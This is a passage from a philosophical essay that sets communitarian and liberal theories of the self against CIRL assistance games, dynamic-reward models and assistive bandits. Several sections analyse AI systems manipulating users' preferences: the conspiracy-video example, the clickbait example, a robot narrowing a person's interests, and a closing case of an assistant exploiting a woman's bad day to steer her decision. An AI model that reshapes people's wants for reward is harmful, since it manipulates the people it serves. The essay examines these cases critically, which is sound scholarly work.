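Rawls had more to explain than the designers of CIRL do, because *A Theory of Justice* says outright that "the self is prior to the ends which are affirmed by it". In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1985) replied that the original position is only a "device of representation" for our convictions about which reasons are fair. Most of us think, for example, that being rich is no reason to propose principles that favour the rich, and the veil represents this conviction by limiting what the parties know. Anyone can enter the original position at any time by arguing within its limits. According to Rawls, this does not commit her to a theory of the self any more than playing Monopoly commits her to thinking that she is a landlord in a desperate rivalry. He names Sandel in a footnote and calls him mistaken.

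Rawls conceded that disclaiming metaphysics isn't enough, since a theory can depend on it whatever its author intends. He therefore set out the conception of the person that his theory does need, a conception of citizens that applies only to society's main political, social and economic institutions. A citizen who converts to another religion keeps her property and basic rights, and for questions of political justice she remains the same person. Rawls calls this her public identity. He allows that her nonpublic identity may change completely, as Saul of Tarsus's did when he became Paul the Apostle.

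Rawls accepts much of Sandel's view as it applies to private life. He writes that people may find it "simply unthinkable" to view themselves apart from certain convictions and loyalties, and that they might see no point in carrying on if they suddenly lost them.

Rosen also defends Rawls's sentence about the self being prior to its ends. He points out that it sums up an argument against hedonism, and that elsewhere in the book Rawls says we choose between future desires in the light of the ones we already have. On this reading, no single set of ends fixes who a person is, but she never stands apart from all her ends. She is more believable than either Kant's or Hume's extreme, and she differs from H because H never has to decide what to want next.

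### Sandel's rejoinder

Sandel (1994), in *Political Liberalism*, a review of Rawls's 1993 book of the same name, answered the new position. He used much of the review again in *A Response to Rawls' Political Liberalism*, the closing chapter of the 1998 edition of his own book. (Richard Dagger complains in *The Sandelian Republic and the Encumbered Self* (1999) that the new edition does not respond to Kymlicka or other critics.)

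Sandel asks what supports the original position once Rawls has given up the Kantian self. A thought experiment that hides our ends can guide us only if its design reflects something about who we are, or would be in a just society. If our capacity to choose ends is more fundamental to us than the ends themselves, it makes sense to reason about justice without considering those ends. Otherwise, we need another reason to leave out our best understanding of how to live.

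Rawls answers that citizens of modern democracies disagree about the good life and already separate their public identity from their personal one. To Sandel, this means that people with unchosen obligations are still unencumbered selves in politics, where their religious duties count as "just things people want", with no more standing than any other want.

Sandel also denies that setting moral questions aside is always reasonable. In 1858 Stephen Douglas proposed that the United States take no national position on slavery and let each territory decide. Abraham Lincoln replied that only someone who saw nothing wrong in slavery could be neutral about it. Sandel concludes that it may be reasonable to set a grave moral question aside only if a particular answer to it is true.

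Rawls has the stronger argument about what he was committed to. A device needs a justification, but the justification can be political, and people can think that courts should treat converts and lifelong believers alike without believing in a bare self. Sandel can still demand that anyone who uses an artificial person to reach conclusions about real people explain why those conclusions carry over. Han Shuifa (1997) makes a related point in *桑德爾對羅爾斯《正義論》的批評*, a Chinese review of Sandel's first book, arguing that the distinction between imaginary parties and real people does not answer an objection to the theory's concepts.

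### When "only a model" is a good defence

Rawls's reply applies almost unchanged to CIRL, since H is an artificial figure and θ represents what the robot doesn't know. This fully answers anyone who reads the 2016 paper as a theory of persons, but it leaves open whether a machine that treats a real woman as H will treat her well.

For an assistant, we can test whether an idealisation is harmless one decision at a time, by checking whether a more accurate model would have the robot do the same thing. The paperclip robot passes because, after seeing two staples, it makes ninety more whether or not it wrongly takes the human for an expert who ignores it. Monopoly passes because nobody owes any rent when the game is over, but that reason doesn't apply to an assistant that sends the letter or signs the lease. If the assistant talks to people, what it tells them is also part of what it does, so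 advice that would have been right anyway can still go wrong if the assistant explains it in terms that misdescribe the person's life.

The defence is harder to apply to a personal assistant because Rawls limits his conception of the person to constitutions, courts and the economy. Most of what people ask such an assistant to do concerns jobs, homes, friends and family, where Rawls says they may be unable to view themselves apart from their attachments.

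### A woman deciding whether to leave

Suppose a woman of thirty grew up in a strict religious community whose members lose touch with anyone who leaves. She is offered a job in a distant city and asks an assistant to help her decide. The assistant scores her options as a CIRL robot would. The move is worth 12 to her in income, study and privacy. If she stays, she keeps her membership, which is worth m to her, and m is part of her θ.

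If she has already decided whether to stay, the model does no harm. The assistant helps her stay if m is above 12 and helps her go if m is below 12, so she gets the help she wanted, even though "worth m" may be a poor description of what the community is to her.

Rosen defends liberalism in a similar way in discussing *Thornton v. Caldor* (1985), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let sabbath observers take their sabbath off work. Justice O'Connor reasoned that all employees would value the right to pick their day off. Sandel objected that this confuses the right to perform a duty with the right to make a choice, since sabbath observers don't pick the day. Rosen tends to think the court was right. But he says a liberal who disagreed could give the believer's claim extra weight because her preference is more intense, without treating duties as special. A large m would give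 the woman's claim extra weight in the same way.

The harm comes while she is still undecided. The assistant doesn't know m, so it acts on the mean of its belief. Suppose it treats every value from 0 to 20 as equally likely, as it might for membership of a choir. The mean is then 10, and the assistant favours the move by 2. Now suppose its designer allows a one-in-five chance that the tie is constitutive, so that she could not leave without having to work out again who she is. The designer must also enter a value of m for that case. If the value is 15, the overall mean is 11 and the assistant still favours the move. If it is 60, the overall mean is 20 and the assistant favours staying. The advice changes from moving to staying when the value entered for that case passes 20.

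Nobody has measured that number, and Sandel would presumably deny that there is anything to measure. It would have to represent how much income, study and privacy make up for no longer knowing who she is. Choosing it also means taking a position on her religion. If the community's teaching is true, she may lose something by leaving that no salary could make up for, and entering 15 means assuming that she would lose no such thing. An assistant that serves people of every faith has a good Rawlsian reason not to judge whether the teaching is true, but Lincoln's point against Douglas applies to the assistant too, because it can't put a number on the loss without taking a view of what she would lose.

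People do leave such communities, sometimes for jobs, so there may well be some offer at which she would go, and that offer would reveal m. But her choice would reveal m only after she had made it, and she is asking for help now.

A sensible assistant would ask her before doing anything. In the game, her answer would settle the matter, since H knows her θ and shares the robot's interest in getting the answer right. But the woman says she doesn't know. If the assistant treats this as a vague report of a middling m, it goes back to its mean and starts on the lease. If it were built on a model in which the tie is part of who she is, it would probably ask the employer for more time instead, or suggest that she talk to a cousin who left and a friend who came back. In a CIRL game, those conversations could give the robot evidence about θ, but they could not help H find out what she wants. Because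 the idealisation has changed what the assistant does, the designer can no longer defend it as only a model.

For some decisions, though, the assistant should treat the woman as H. If she leaves, she should keep her account, her messages and her authority over the assistant, just as Rawls's convert keeps her property. If the assistant treated her as a new person after she left, it might be unsure whether her old instructions still counted, or whether her parents could speak for the person she used to be. She is safer if the assistant treats her as the same person whatever she now believes.

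## Fixed ends, and models in which the reward changes

Unlike H, who can't question anything in θ, the woman in the strict community can ask, while making up her mind, whether she ought to care about her membership as much as she does.

H doesn't choose her ends, so she is a poor example of the liberal claim that people do. She is closer to Sandel's radically situated subject, which cannot step back from its desires. Sandel rejects both this subject and the unencumbered self. In his view, people are attached to their ends but can still reflect on them.

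H is only partly like the radically situated subject, because that subject changes whenever its circumstances do, and nothing that happens in a CIRL game can change θ. H doesn't choose her ends, but that alone doesn't support the communitarians, because they think a person finds her ends in her history and her ties to other people, and H's come from a random draw.

### Ends that a person can re-examine

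In *Liberalism and Communitarianism*, Will Kymlicka (1988) replies to Sandel that liberals don't need the strong form of the claim about choice. He denies that choosing is valuable for its own sake. If it were, someone who had chosen a spouse twenty times would have a better life than someone who never had reason to question her first choice. A person writes a book because she has something worth saying, and her freedom matters because it lets her say it.

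Kymlicka's 1989 book argues that liberals do need the claim that "no end or goal is exempt from possible re-examination". *The Liberal-Communitarian Debate* (Levrau, 2015) quotes the passage at length. Kymlicka accepts that nobody can set aside all her ends at once and choose from nowhere. When she reasons about how to live, she compares herself as she is with herself as she might be, and both selves have ends. Some of her ends stay fixed while she examines others, but no particular end has to stay fixed every time. Rawls endorsed this reply in *Political Liberalism*.

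Levrau thinks Kymlicka still relies on the unencumbered self. He distinguishes a person's character, which can include ends she regards as part of her, from the chooser who persists when her character changes. If the chooser can revise every end, Levrau argues, then no end is part of the chooser, and Sandel was right about what liberals assume. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow. A choir can replace all its singers over twenty years without ever having none. In the same way, a person might be able to revise each of her ends without ever existing apart from all of them.

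The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out another objection, that some attachments may be so deep that a person can't give them up without serious psychological damage. A child's attachment to its mother might be one. But a grown woman can conclude that her attachment to her mother has harmed her and still be unable to give it up. Kymlicka's claim about re-examination is consistent with such cases, but his stronger statements that any end can actually be revised may not be.

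A fixed θ fails even Kymlicka's more modest test. Suppose we add a move to the paperclip game that lets H change her θ from 0.2 to 0.8. If she switches, the robot will learn of it and make ninety paperclips, which are worth 90 × 0.2 = 18 by her present θ. If she doesn't, it will make ninety staples, worth 72. She therefore keeps her θ, and she would do the same whatever the two values were, because no plan can be better by her present θ than the plan that is best by it. She might switch if somebody paid her to, or if θ already gave weight to changing her mind. Otherwise, if she examines θ using only θ as her standard, she will always endorse it.

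Kymlicka thinks we need to be able to revise our ends because we can be wrong about what is valuable, and new experiences can show us that we were. H can't be wrong in this way, since nothing in the game makes one θ more correct than another. CIRL also excludes the possibility that the woman's real θ stays fixed while she gradually finds out what it is, because H sees θ at the start.

How much the failure matters depends on how long the game lasts. Kymlicka says that many people go years without any reason to question their basic commitments. A fixed θ is therefore harmless when the assistant is booking a train, but it would be a bad assumption in an assistant that learned a person's ends when she was nineteen and still acted on them when she was forty. P₀ supplies θ only once, which conflicts with Kymlicka's view, in a later book quoted by Levrau, that freedom of choice "is not a one-shot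 affair".

### Different rewards at home and at work

The mildest way to let a person's values change is to let them vary with where she is and what role she is in, and CIRL already allows this. Its reward function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), depends on the state s as well as on θ. If the state records whether she is at work or at home, a fixed θ can contain one set of weights for work and another for home.

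A reward of this kind would describe some people well. In *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, MacIntyre (1999) recalls a 1970s study of the American electric power industry in which he took part. Executives answered substantially the same questions somewhat differently depending on whether they were answering as executives, parents or concerned citizens, and they seemed unaware of it. They could treat a reduction in overall power use as a serious option when they spoke as citizens, but not when they spoke as executives. MacIntyre calls this compartmentalization and thinks it is typical of modern societies, in which each sphere of life has its own norms and people in one sphere seldom meet the people they know from another.

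Suppose that supporting a plan to cut power use is worth −2 to an executive at work and 5 to her at home, and that opposing it is worth 2 at work and −5 at home. She gets a total of 3 if she supports the plan everywhere and −3 if she opposes it everywhere. She gets the most, 7, by removing the plan from the company's forecast on Tuesday and writing to the regulator in favour of it on Saturday. An assistant that had learned her θ perfectly would help her do both.

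A designer could try to fix this by subtracting a penalty whenever she contradicts herself. With any penalty above 4, she would support the plan everywhere, but only because 5 is more than 2. If the numbers for work had been larger, the same penalty might have led her to oppose the plan everywhere. MacIntyre wants her to find out which of the two standards she can defend.

Some differences between roles are legitimate, as MacIntyre accepts. An examiner should give the prize to the candidate with the highest marks, even if winning will make an already insufferable person worse. A clerk in a lost property office should not return a handgun to an owner he knows is dangerously paranoid, even though returning property is his job. Both roles require disregarding a consequence, but only the examiner is right to do so. A context-dependent reward could give the disregarded consequence zero weight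 in both cases, but an assistant that has correctly learned the clerk's weights has no way to evaluate whether zero is the right weight.

MacIntyre's main example is J, an imaginary railway official who learned early in his career to take no interest in what his trains carried. He kept the habit later, when his trains carried munitions and took Jews to extermination camps. Afterwards he said sincerely that he did not know, and that it was not for someone in his position to know. An assistant that had inferred the reward J acted on at work would have scheduled the trains and told him nothing about the passengers.

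MacIntyre thinks that J lacked the ability to stand back from his role and question its standards. This brings him surprisingly close to Kymlicka, as does his claim that a moral agent must understand herself as having an identity other than those of her roles. The two differ mainly over what this ability requires. MacIntyre argues that a person can be justifiably confident in her own judgement only if friends, relatives and colleagues have tested it. So she needs places in everyday life, such as some households, workplaces and churches, where people question established standards together and can act on what they conclude. Adding contexts to the model's state describes a divided life in more detail but doesn't provide any such place.

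He also names two virtues that a divided person lacks. Integrity means being the same kind of person in every setting, and constancy means pursuing the same goods over a long time, whatever new settings demand. Constancy is an achievement, because a constant person could be distracted or redirected and has learned not to be. H's θ stays the same by definition, so constancy is not an argument for a fixed θ.

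### A model in which the reward parameter can move

If θ changes during play, the model needs a rule for how it changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) supplies one. Russell and Anca Dragan co-wrote both this paper and the CIRL paper. The 2024 paper's model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), has five parts.

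- S, the set of world states.
- Θ, the set of reward parameters. A parameter here stands for the person's whole "cognitive state", which includes her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences.
- A, the set of actions open to the AI system.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), a transition rule. Given the present state, the present θ and the system's action, it gives the probability of each combination of next state and next θ.
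- R_θ, one reward function for each θ in Θ.

The transition rule includes θ alongside the world state, so the system's actions can change what the person wants just as they change anything else. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues deliberately excluded this possibility from their 2026 game.

Once θ can change, each R_θ may assign a different value to the same action. A policy is optimal with respect to a particular θ if it earns the most total reward when R_θ evaluates every step, including the steps at which the person had some other θ. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could come to have. In such a case, the instruction to do what the person wants doesn't determine a policy until somebody decides which of her wants should count.

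In CIRL, the robot's difficulty is that it doesn't know θ, which it can learn by watching the human. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows every reward function and exactly how θ changes, but a difficulty remains.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example has one world state and a user called Bob, who is in either his natural cognitive state or an influenced one. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to the natural state. Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 in his natural state and at 100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. We can set the value of doing nothing to 0.

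Suppose the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, and Bob starts in his natural state. The first conspiracy video lowers the total by 100 and puts him in the influenced state, where each further video adds 100. The net change is zero over two steps, a gain of 100 over three, and a gain of 800 over ten. So whenever the system plans for more than two steps, its best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

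The same ten videos are worth −1,000 by Bob's original ends and 1,000 by his later ends. The best policy by his original ends is never to show him any. No policy is optimal by both sets of ends, so the case is normatively ambiguous. Most people will feel that Bob's original ends should take priority, but nothing in the definition gives them priority.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple games with two reward parameters, in which the system can move the person irreversibly from the first to the second. If the long-run average reward after the move is higher than the best average available without it, a system that maximises the ratings she gives at each step, and plans far enough ahead, will always move her. This can happen without anyone wanting the system to manipulate people, as long as it counts their later satisfaction and can affect what satisfies them.

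### Eight answers to the question of which ends count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, which they call objectives, for deciding which reward functions should evaluate the system's actions.

| Objective | Which evaluations count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, the θ she has then | Rewards changing her into someone easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The θ she ends up with, applied to every step | Ignores all her earlier objections to the change |
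| Initial reward | The θ she starts with, applied to every step | Can hold her to ends she would have outgrown, and can make her later life miserable by her own later standards |
| Natural shifts reward | The θ she would have had at each step if the system had done nothing | Gives up on helping her become better than she would have been anyway, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The θ she has at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how θ would have developed | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
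| Myopic reward | Her present θ, looking one step ahead | Can reward influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One θ that the designer considers correct | Requires somebody to decide which θ is correct, and pursuing it may move her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every θ she could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

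Carroll and colleagues show that a system can have a reason to change θ even under initial reward, which looks like the safest of these objectives because it ignores every later θ. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life and rate each further step of it at −10. Under initial reward, the assistant should still turn him into a poet and go on encouraging him indefinitely, changing his ends to serve the ones he used to have.

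Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably help either. It would protect Bob, because the conspiracy videos take three steps to raise the reward. But clickbait raises a user's reward immediately and damages her trust in the recommendations later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will recommend clickbait that a system planning further ahead would avoid.

Carroll and colleagues' own objective, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguously desirable"), is the most cautious. It first keeps only the policies that score at least as high as doing nothing under every possible θ. It then removes any policy if another scores higher under some θ and no lower under any. The remaining policies can influence the person, as long as all of the person's possible selves, present and future, agree that the influence is no worse than doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy they all accept is leaving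 him alone.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no correct objective to find. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose preferences change, usually in ways everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of how to do it. That hope is reasonable, but good friends may be able to do this because they know how the person's old and new ends are connected, which the DR-MDP does not represent.

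### The paperclip game with changing ends

Letting θ change in the paperclip game shows what is missing. Suppose the human has θ = 0.2 when she picks up the wire and θ = 0.8 when the finished goods are ready. The robot knows both values in advance and did nothing to cause the change.

| Robot makes | Worth by her old ends (θ = 0.2) | Worth by her new ends (θ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| (0,90) | 72 | 18 |
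| (50,50) | 50 | 50 |
| (90,0) | 18 | 72 |

Initial reward favours ninety staples, and final reward favours ninety paperclips. Real-time reward favours staples if the reward arrives when the robot makes the batch, and paperclips if it arrives when the human uses it.

ParetoUD gives an odd result here. It allowed almost nothing in Bob's case, but in this case it allows either all three batches or only one, depending on what counts as inaction. If inaction means making nothing, all three batches are better than inaction by both sets of ends, and none is better than another by both, so the robot may make any of them. If inaction means continuing to make fifty of each, as the robot did last week, only the mixed batch is allowed, because each of the others falls to 18 by one set of ends.

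The obvious compromise, giving equal weight to her old and new ends, treats a woman who has changed her mind like one whose ends are fixed but unknown to the robot. With equal weights, ninety staples or ninety paperclips average 45 and fifty of each average 50, so the robot makes the mixed batch. It would do the same calculation for a woman whose ends never change if it thought her θ was equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The same holds for any other weighting, since a weight of 70% on the old ends has the same effect as a 70% probability that θ is 0.2.

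Suppose that the robot can influence θ. The best batch is worth 72 to a woman with θ = 0.2. It would be worth 90 if her θ were 0, so that she cared only about staples, and 50 if her θ were 0.5. A robot that maximised her reward, as measured by whatever θ she had at the time, would therefore have an incentive to narrow her interests until she cared about a single product. Sandel's complaint about American economic policy, that it considered how well the economy satisfies people's preferences but not how it forms them, applies directly to this robot.

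This calculation also assumes that a unit of reward at θ = 0 is worth the same as a unit at θ = 0.5, and nothing in the game justifies that. We set the scale by making the two weights add up to 1. That choice made no difference to what the robot should do for a given person while θ was fixed, but it affects the robot's plans for her once θ can change.

### What a story would add to a transition rule

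MacIntyre's clever child, who learns chess for sweets, fits Bob's numbers almost perfectly. Suppose that she rates a chess lesson at −100 while the game bores her and at 100 once she loves it, and that without lessons she goes back to being bored. The two cases are now the same DR-MDP. If we should leave Bob alone under a given objective, we should also keep the child away from chess under it, and if we should teach the child, we should also feed Bob conspiracy theories. A designer who used a privileged reward could choose the later θ for the child and the earlier one for Bob, but only by first deciding which change was good. Carroll and colleagues make the same general point, that a new story about the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable.

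Unlike the child, Bob now has false beliefs. Because a cognitive state includes beliefs, the model represents his change as a change of reward, although he may have wanted the truth all along and only been mistaken about where to find it. If so, his ends never changed, and a designer could reasonably evaluate the videos by what he would want if he knew the facts. This won't help with the child, because the lessons didn't correct a false belief about chess. Before them, she had no idea what a good endgame was, and now she cares about playing one.

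For MacIntyre, it matters that her change makes sense as part of a story. She began by playing for sweets, became good enough to notice that some moves were better than others, and can now explain by the standards of chess why she was missing something when she wanted only the sweets. Her new ends connect to something in her old life, such as a liking for difficult puzzles. Bob can tell a story too, probably about waking up, so the later person's approval of the change can't be enough. This is also why final reward fails. MacIntyre's 1999 lecture suggests also testing whether she can defend her new standards to people who don't share them, and whether she has let them question her. That test isn't foolproof, since the people around her may be unreliable, as MacIntyre admits, but it at least examines the right thing, how she got from one set of ends to the other.

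The transition rule contains only part of this. It gives the probability that θ moves from 0.2 to 0.8 after a certain action in a certain state. If it matters how the person's ends changed, a modeller can include the person's history in the state, and Carroll and colleagues let an objective score a whole sequence of states, actions and reward parameters. In principle, an objective could therefore give higher scores to sequences in which later ends develop intelligibly from earlier ones. None of the eight objectives does this. Six add up rewards step by step, myopic reward counts only a single step, and ParetoUD compares sums of rewards. To score sequences by intelligibility, the modeller would need a way to tell an intelligible change from an arbitrary one, and would have to find it outside the model.

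In a doctoral thesis on MacIntyre and work, Sinnicks distinguishes the narrative a person lives from the narratives people tell to understand a life. A sequence of θs is at best a record of the lived narrative. When the woman from the strict community looks back five years after leaving, her later θ can give a new score to her years there, and the DR-MDP represents that. But she may also say that what she once called loyalty was partly fear, or that she had always cared about honesty and the community was where she learned to. These redescriptions connect her two sets of ends and may change what she does next, such as whether she writes to her parents.

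The DR-MDP also leaves out the person's own part in the change. All the actions in A belong to the AI system, so Bob's θ changes only when the system changes it or when the transition rule returns it to its natural value. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly evaluate a change from one reward function to another. Bob can therefore dislike the videos, but he can't object to becoming a conspiracy theorist as such. His ends change without his re-examining them, and Kymlicka's test requires that he be able to re-examine them. He is also much closer than H was to the radically situated subject, because his circumstances determine what he wants and he still has no distance from it.

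## Private knowledge of one's own ends

A person has to know she has an end before she can re-examine it. H always knows hers, because she observes θ all at once and without error before her first move. Taylor and Sandel both thought that real people know their ends less well, and often need other people's help to know them better.

### What the model gains from a human who knows herself

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition, the robot's policy can depend on everything the two players have seen and done, and H's policy can depend on all of that plus θ. So H knows everything the robot knows. If she knows how the robot interprets her moves, she can even calculate its current belief about θ, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out. The robot can ask her questions but can't tell her anything she doesn't already know, so information about her ends can flow only from her to the robot.

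The reduction to a single coordinator is manageable because θ is the only private information. With 100 world states and 10 possible values of θ, the coordinator has 1,000 combinations to track. Suppose instead that H can't see θ and gets a private hint about it at each step, either encouraging or discouraging. After 20 steps there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of hints, which brings the total to about a billion combinations. Summarizing the hints can reduce this a lot. If only the number of encouraging hints matters, for example, there are 21 possibilities instead of a million. But the coordinator would still have to track what H has learned about her own θ, in addition to its true value.

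Recent versions of the game mostly keep the assumption that the human knows what she wants. In the 2026 model by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human's policy turns her "private preference" directly into an action. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a human who needs the robot's advice because she can't identify the acts that would improve her situation. But she is randomly assigned a type, which determines what she reports about her preferences, so she can be wrong only about how to get what she wants.

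### Finding words for a desire

In *Cosmic Connections*, Taylor describes being angry at what someone did and taking the anger for moral indignation. He then realises that he was really disturbed because her action made his own inaction look bad. *Seeing my response under the new description allows me to experience it* (Carrigan, 2024) quotes the passage, in which Taylor says that his feelings then "re-gestalt", or become conflicted where they weren't before.

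Suppose the man in Taylor's case had asked an assistant to help him write an angry letter. His new description of his anger changes the anger itself. He may no longer want to send the letter, and he may feel ashamed, which he didn't before. H's observation of θ, by contrast, leaves θ unchanged. A defender of fixed preferences could say that the man always cared about how he looked to others and has now found this out. That is partly right, since Taylor calls the case one of self-correction, which implies that the first description was mistaken.

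Taylor argues in *The Politics of Recognition* that people can't do this kind of interpreting entirely alone, because "there is no such thing as inward generation, monologically understood". He thinks we learn from others the language we use to interpret ourselves, which includes gesture, art and love as well as words. We also work out who we are in dialogue with what the people who matter to us want to see in us, and sometimes in struggle against it. We keep up the conversation with our parents in our heads even after they die.

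He considers the reply that adults should limit this dependence, needing relationships to fulfil themselves but not to define themselves. He answers that some goods are open to us only when we enjoy them with someone we love. If the things a woman values most are among these goods, the person she shares them with becomes part of her identity.

Taylor's claim about lifelong dialogue is harder to defend than his claim about learning a language. He says that even the hermit is in dialogue, with God, and that the solitary artist addresses a future audience. If imagined listeners count, it is hard to think of a life that would be evidence against him. It seems safe to claim, more narrowly, that what other people say can still change how a person describes her wants. This is enough to distinguish her from H, who can read θ without words.

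### Discovering ends with a friend

Sandel partly agrees with CIRL, since he holds that people discover their ends. He even reinterprets Rawls's original position so that what matters is what the parties discover, not what they decide. He disagrees with the model about how a person discovers her ends and with whom she does so.

In an assistance game, the human, H, discovers her ends, represented by the reward parameter θ, by looking once. In Sandel's example, a friend sometimes sees what a person cares about before that person does. One possible explanation is that the friend is a better observer. Cardiff University's *Have we lost the idea of a critical friend?* attributes a view like this to Aristotle, and gives the example of a friend who notices that someone has lost their zest long before that person does. A modeller could represent this and keep θ fixed by letting H see θ imperfectly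 and giving the friend a separate view of it.

The conversation may instead settle something that wasn't settled before. When two descriptions fit a woman's past equally well, she may help make one of them true by accepting it and living by it. Sandel leaves room for this, but if he accepts it, the model needs more than a better view of θ, because θ had no value for some of her ends at the start.

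A woman has evidence about herself that her friends lack, such as how a service at her church feels to her. Friends also make mistakes, and some want her to stay at the church for their own sake. But her private evidence can still be incomplete or hard to interpret.

### A human who learns her own reward

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) drops the assumption that the human knows the reward parameter θ. In one example, a person tries out ways to organise her desk. A robot that assumes she likes every layout she tries will learn the wrong preferences.

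A multi-armed bandit is like a row of slot machines, called arms, each with its own unknown payout rate. The parameter θ is the list of these rates, and it is drawn at random before the first round. Each round of the assistive version has three steps.

1. The human suggests an arm, based on what the arms have paid so far.
2. The robot sees her suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
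3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid. The robot never sees the payment.

The aim is to minimise regret, the reward the team misses by not pulling the best arm every time.

If the human already knew the best arm and only occasionally made mistakes, the robot could always pull the arm she had suggested most often, and its expected regret would stay below a fixed limit however long they played. With a human who is still learning, the same strategy can keep the robot on a worse arm forever. For example, a familiar desk layout might be worth 5 a day to her, and a new one 8 on average, but the new one happens to go badly the first few times. She goes back to asking for the familiar layout, the robot copies her most frequent request, and they lose an average of 3 a day from then on.

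Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this trap if the human most often suggests the arm with the best record so far. The robot has to keep trying every arm, less and less often, and otherwise pull the one she has suggested most. It therefore makes her retry options she had given up on.

The experiments used simulated humans playing a four-armed bandit for 50 rounds. Each neural network learned to assist one kind of human and was then also paired with the other kinds. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistance.

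| How the simulated human learns | Robot trained for this learner | Robot trained for a human who knows θ |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the arm with the best record, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an arm that just paid, otherwise switches at random | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as she thinks it is the best one | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out well, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
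| Follows a nearly optimal learning rule | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that assumed the human knew θ did worse than one that did not help in four of the five cases. The assumption also led the robot to misread her. For three of the five learners, it gave the true θ less weight after watching five choices than before it saw any.

The human who repeats an arm that just gave a reward is a poor learner, and on her own she would keep losing a fixed share of the rounds. Yet she gained the most from assistance. The robot can tell from her next suggestion whether the last arm gave a reward, so it can do the learning for her. Their regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. In general, the more a human's early suggestions revealed about the best arm, the lower the team's regret.

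In another version, the robot chooses in each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the human pull one. It learned to try all the arms evenly at first, so that she could find out what rewards they gave. Then it watched her choose, and finally it pulled the arm it had identified as best. A robot that assumed she knew θ skipped the first stage.

Unlike the robot in CIRL, this one can help the human learn about herself. This makes it somewhat like Sandel's friend, at least if the friend is understood as a better observer, although the robot knows her ends only through her suggestions. But all the humans were simulated, so the results show how much the assumption can matter, but not how much it matters for real people.

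### The reward that was there all along

Each arm's reward rate is set before anyone pulls it and stays the same afterward. The human may not know θ, but she never misreads the evidence about it, because each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0 and she sees which.

Suppose the woman from the strict community spends a month in the city and is miserable. On the bandit model, the city has given her little reward so far, and she should perhaps try it for longer. But she may not know whether she is homesick, as most people would be, or grieving for something she was wrong to leave. How much the month should count against the city depends on which it is, and her new colleagues and her mother will probably describe it differently. More months would help her decide, but her community loses touch with people who leave, so after a long trial she may be unable to go back. Chan and colleagues acknowledge part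 of this problem, which is that their model leaves out any state of the world that could change between rounds.

Later work extends the model but still assumes that the reward exists in advance. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, extended it to risk-averse people and made the rewards observable. In a separate line of work that is closer to Taylor, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that shopping assistants should help people construct preferences as well as ask about them. For example, someone who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on a hiking boot, can't say what depth she wants.

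The simulated shopper begins with preferences about only a few features of a product. A question is enough to bring out her preferences about some of the others, such as price. For the rest, she needs to see examples or get a technical explanation, depending on the feature. In a study of 25 people who imagined buying a sweater, everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and in 75% of those where they had asked for an explanation.

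Language models did badly at this kind of help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94.3% of the time when it had all the shopper's preferences at the start, but when the shopper had to develop them in conversation, she chose the right product only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models got above 56% in any product category, and none explained technical features without being asked. Newer models may do better.

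The simulation has a right product only because Saracay and colleagues choose it in advance. It is the last item that a real customer bought or rated highly, and its features define what the simulated shopper wants. So the shopper who has never heard of lug depth already has a preferred depth, and the assistant only makes her aware of it. The study of real people doesn't show whether they also have such preferences in advance, because any written answer counted as a preference, whether the person had discovered what she wanted, formed a preference on the spot, or just written something down.

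### Help and manipulation

If θ exists before the inquiry, a designer can tell help from manipulation by checking whether it leads the person toward or away from choices that are better by her true θ. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) tests one of its assistive robots against a "true θ*" in this way. In other experiments, its robots change what a simulated human wants, such as which tray she wants to put an object on.

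This standard doesn't work for an end that the conversation helps to form, because there is no earlier θ to compare it with. It also isn't enough that the person agrees afterwards, as Bob did. Taylor describes women in patriarchal societies who sincerely accepted a demeaning picture of themselves and were harmed by it, so that they couldn't take up new opportunities when they came.

Two assistants might talk to the woman while she is deciding whether to leave. The first tells her that she has mentioned her sister in every message about the move and the salary only once, and asks what she makes of that. She can check the count, or reply that she is worried about her sister's debts, which the salary would help to pay. The second assistant has predicted that she will move if she comes to feel like an outsider, so it waits until she has had a bad day and then tells her that she never really belonged.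 She might decide to move after either conversation, and the second assistant's remark might be true.

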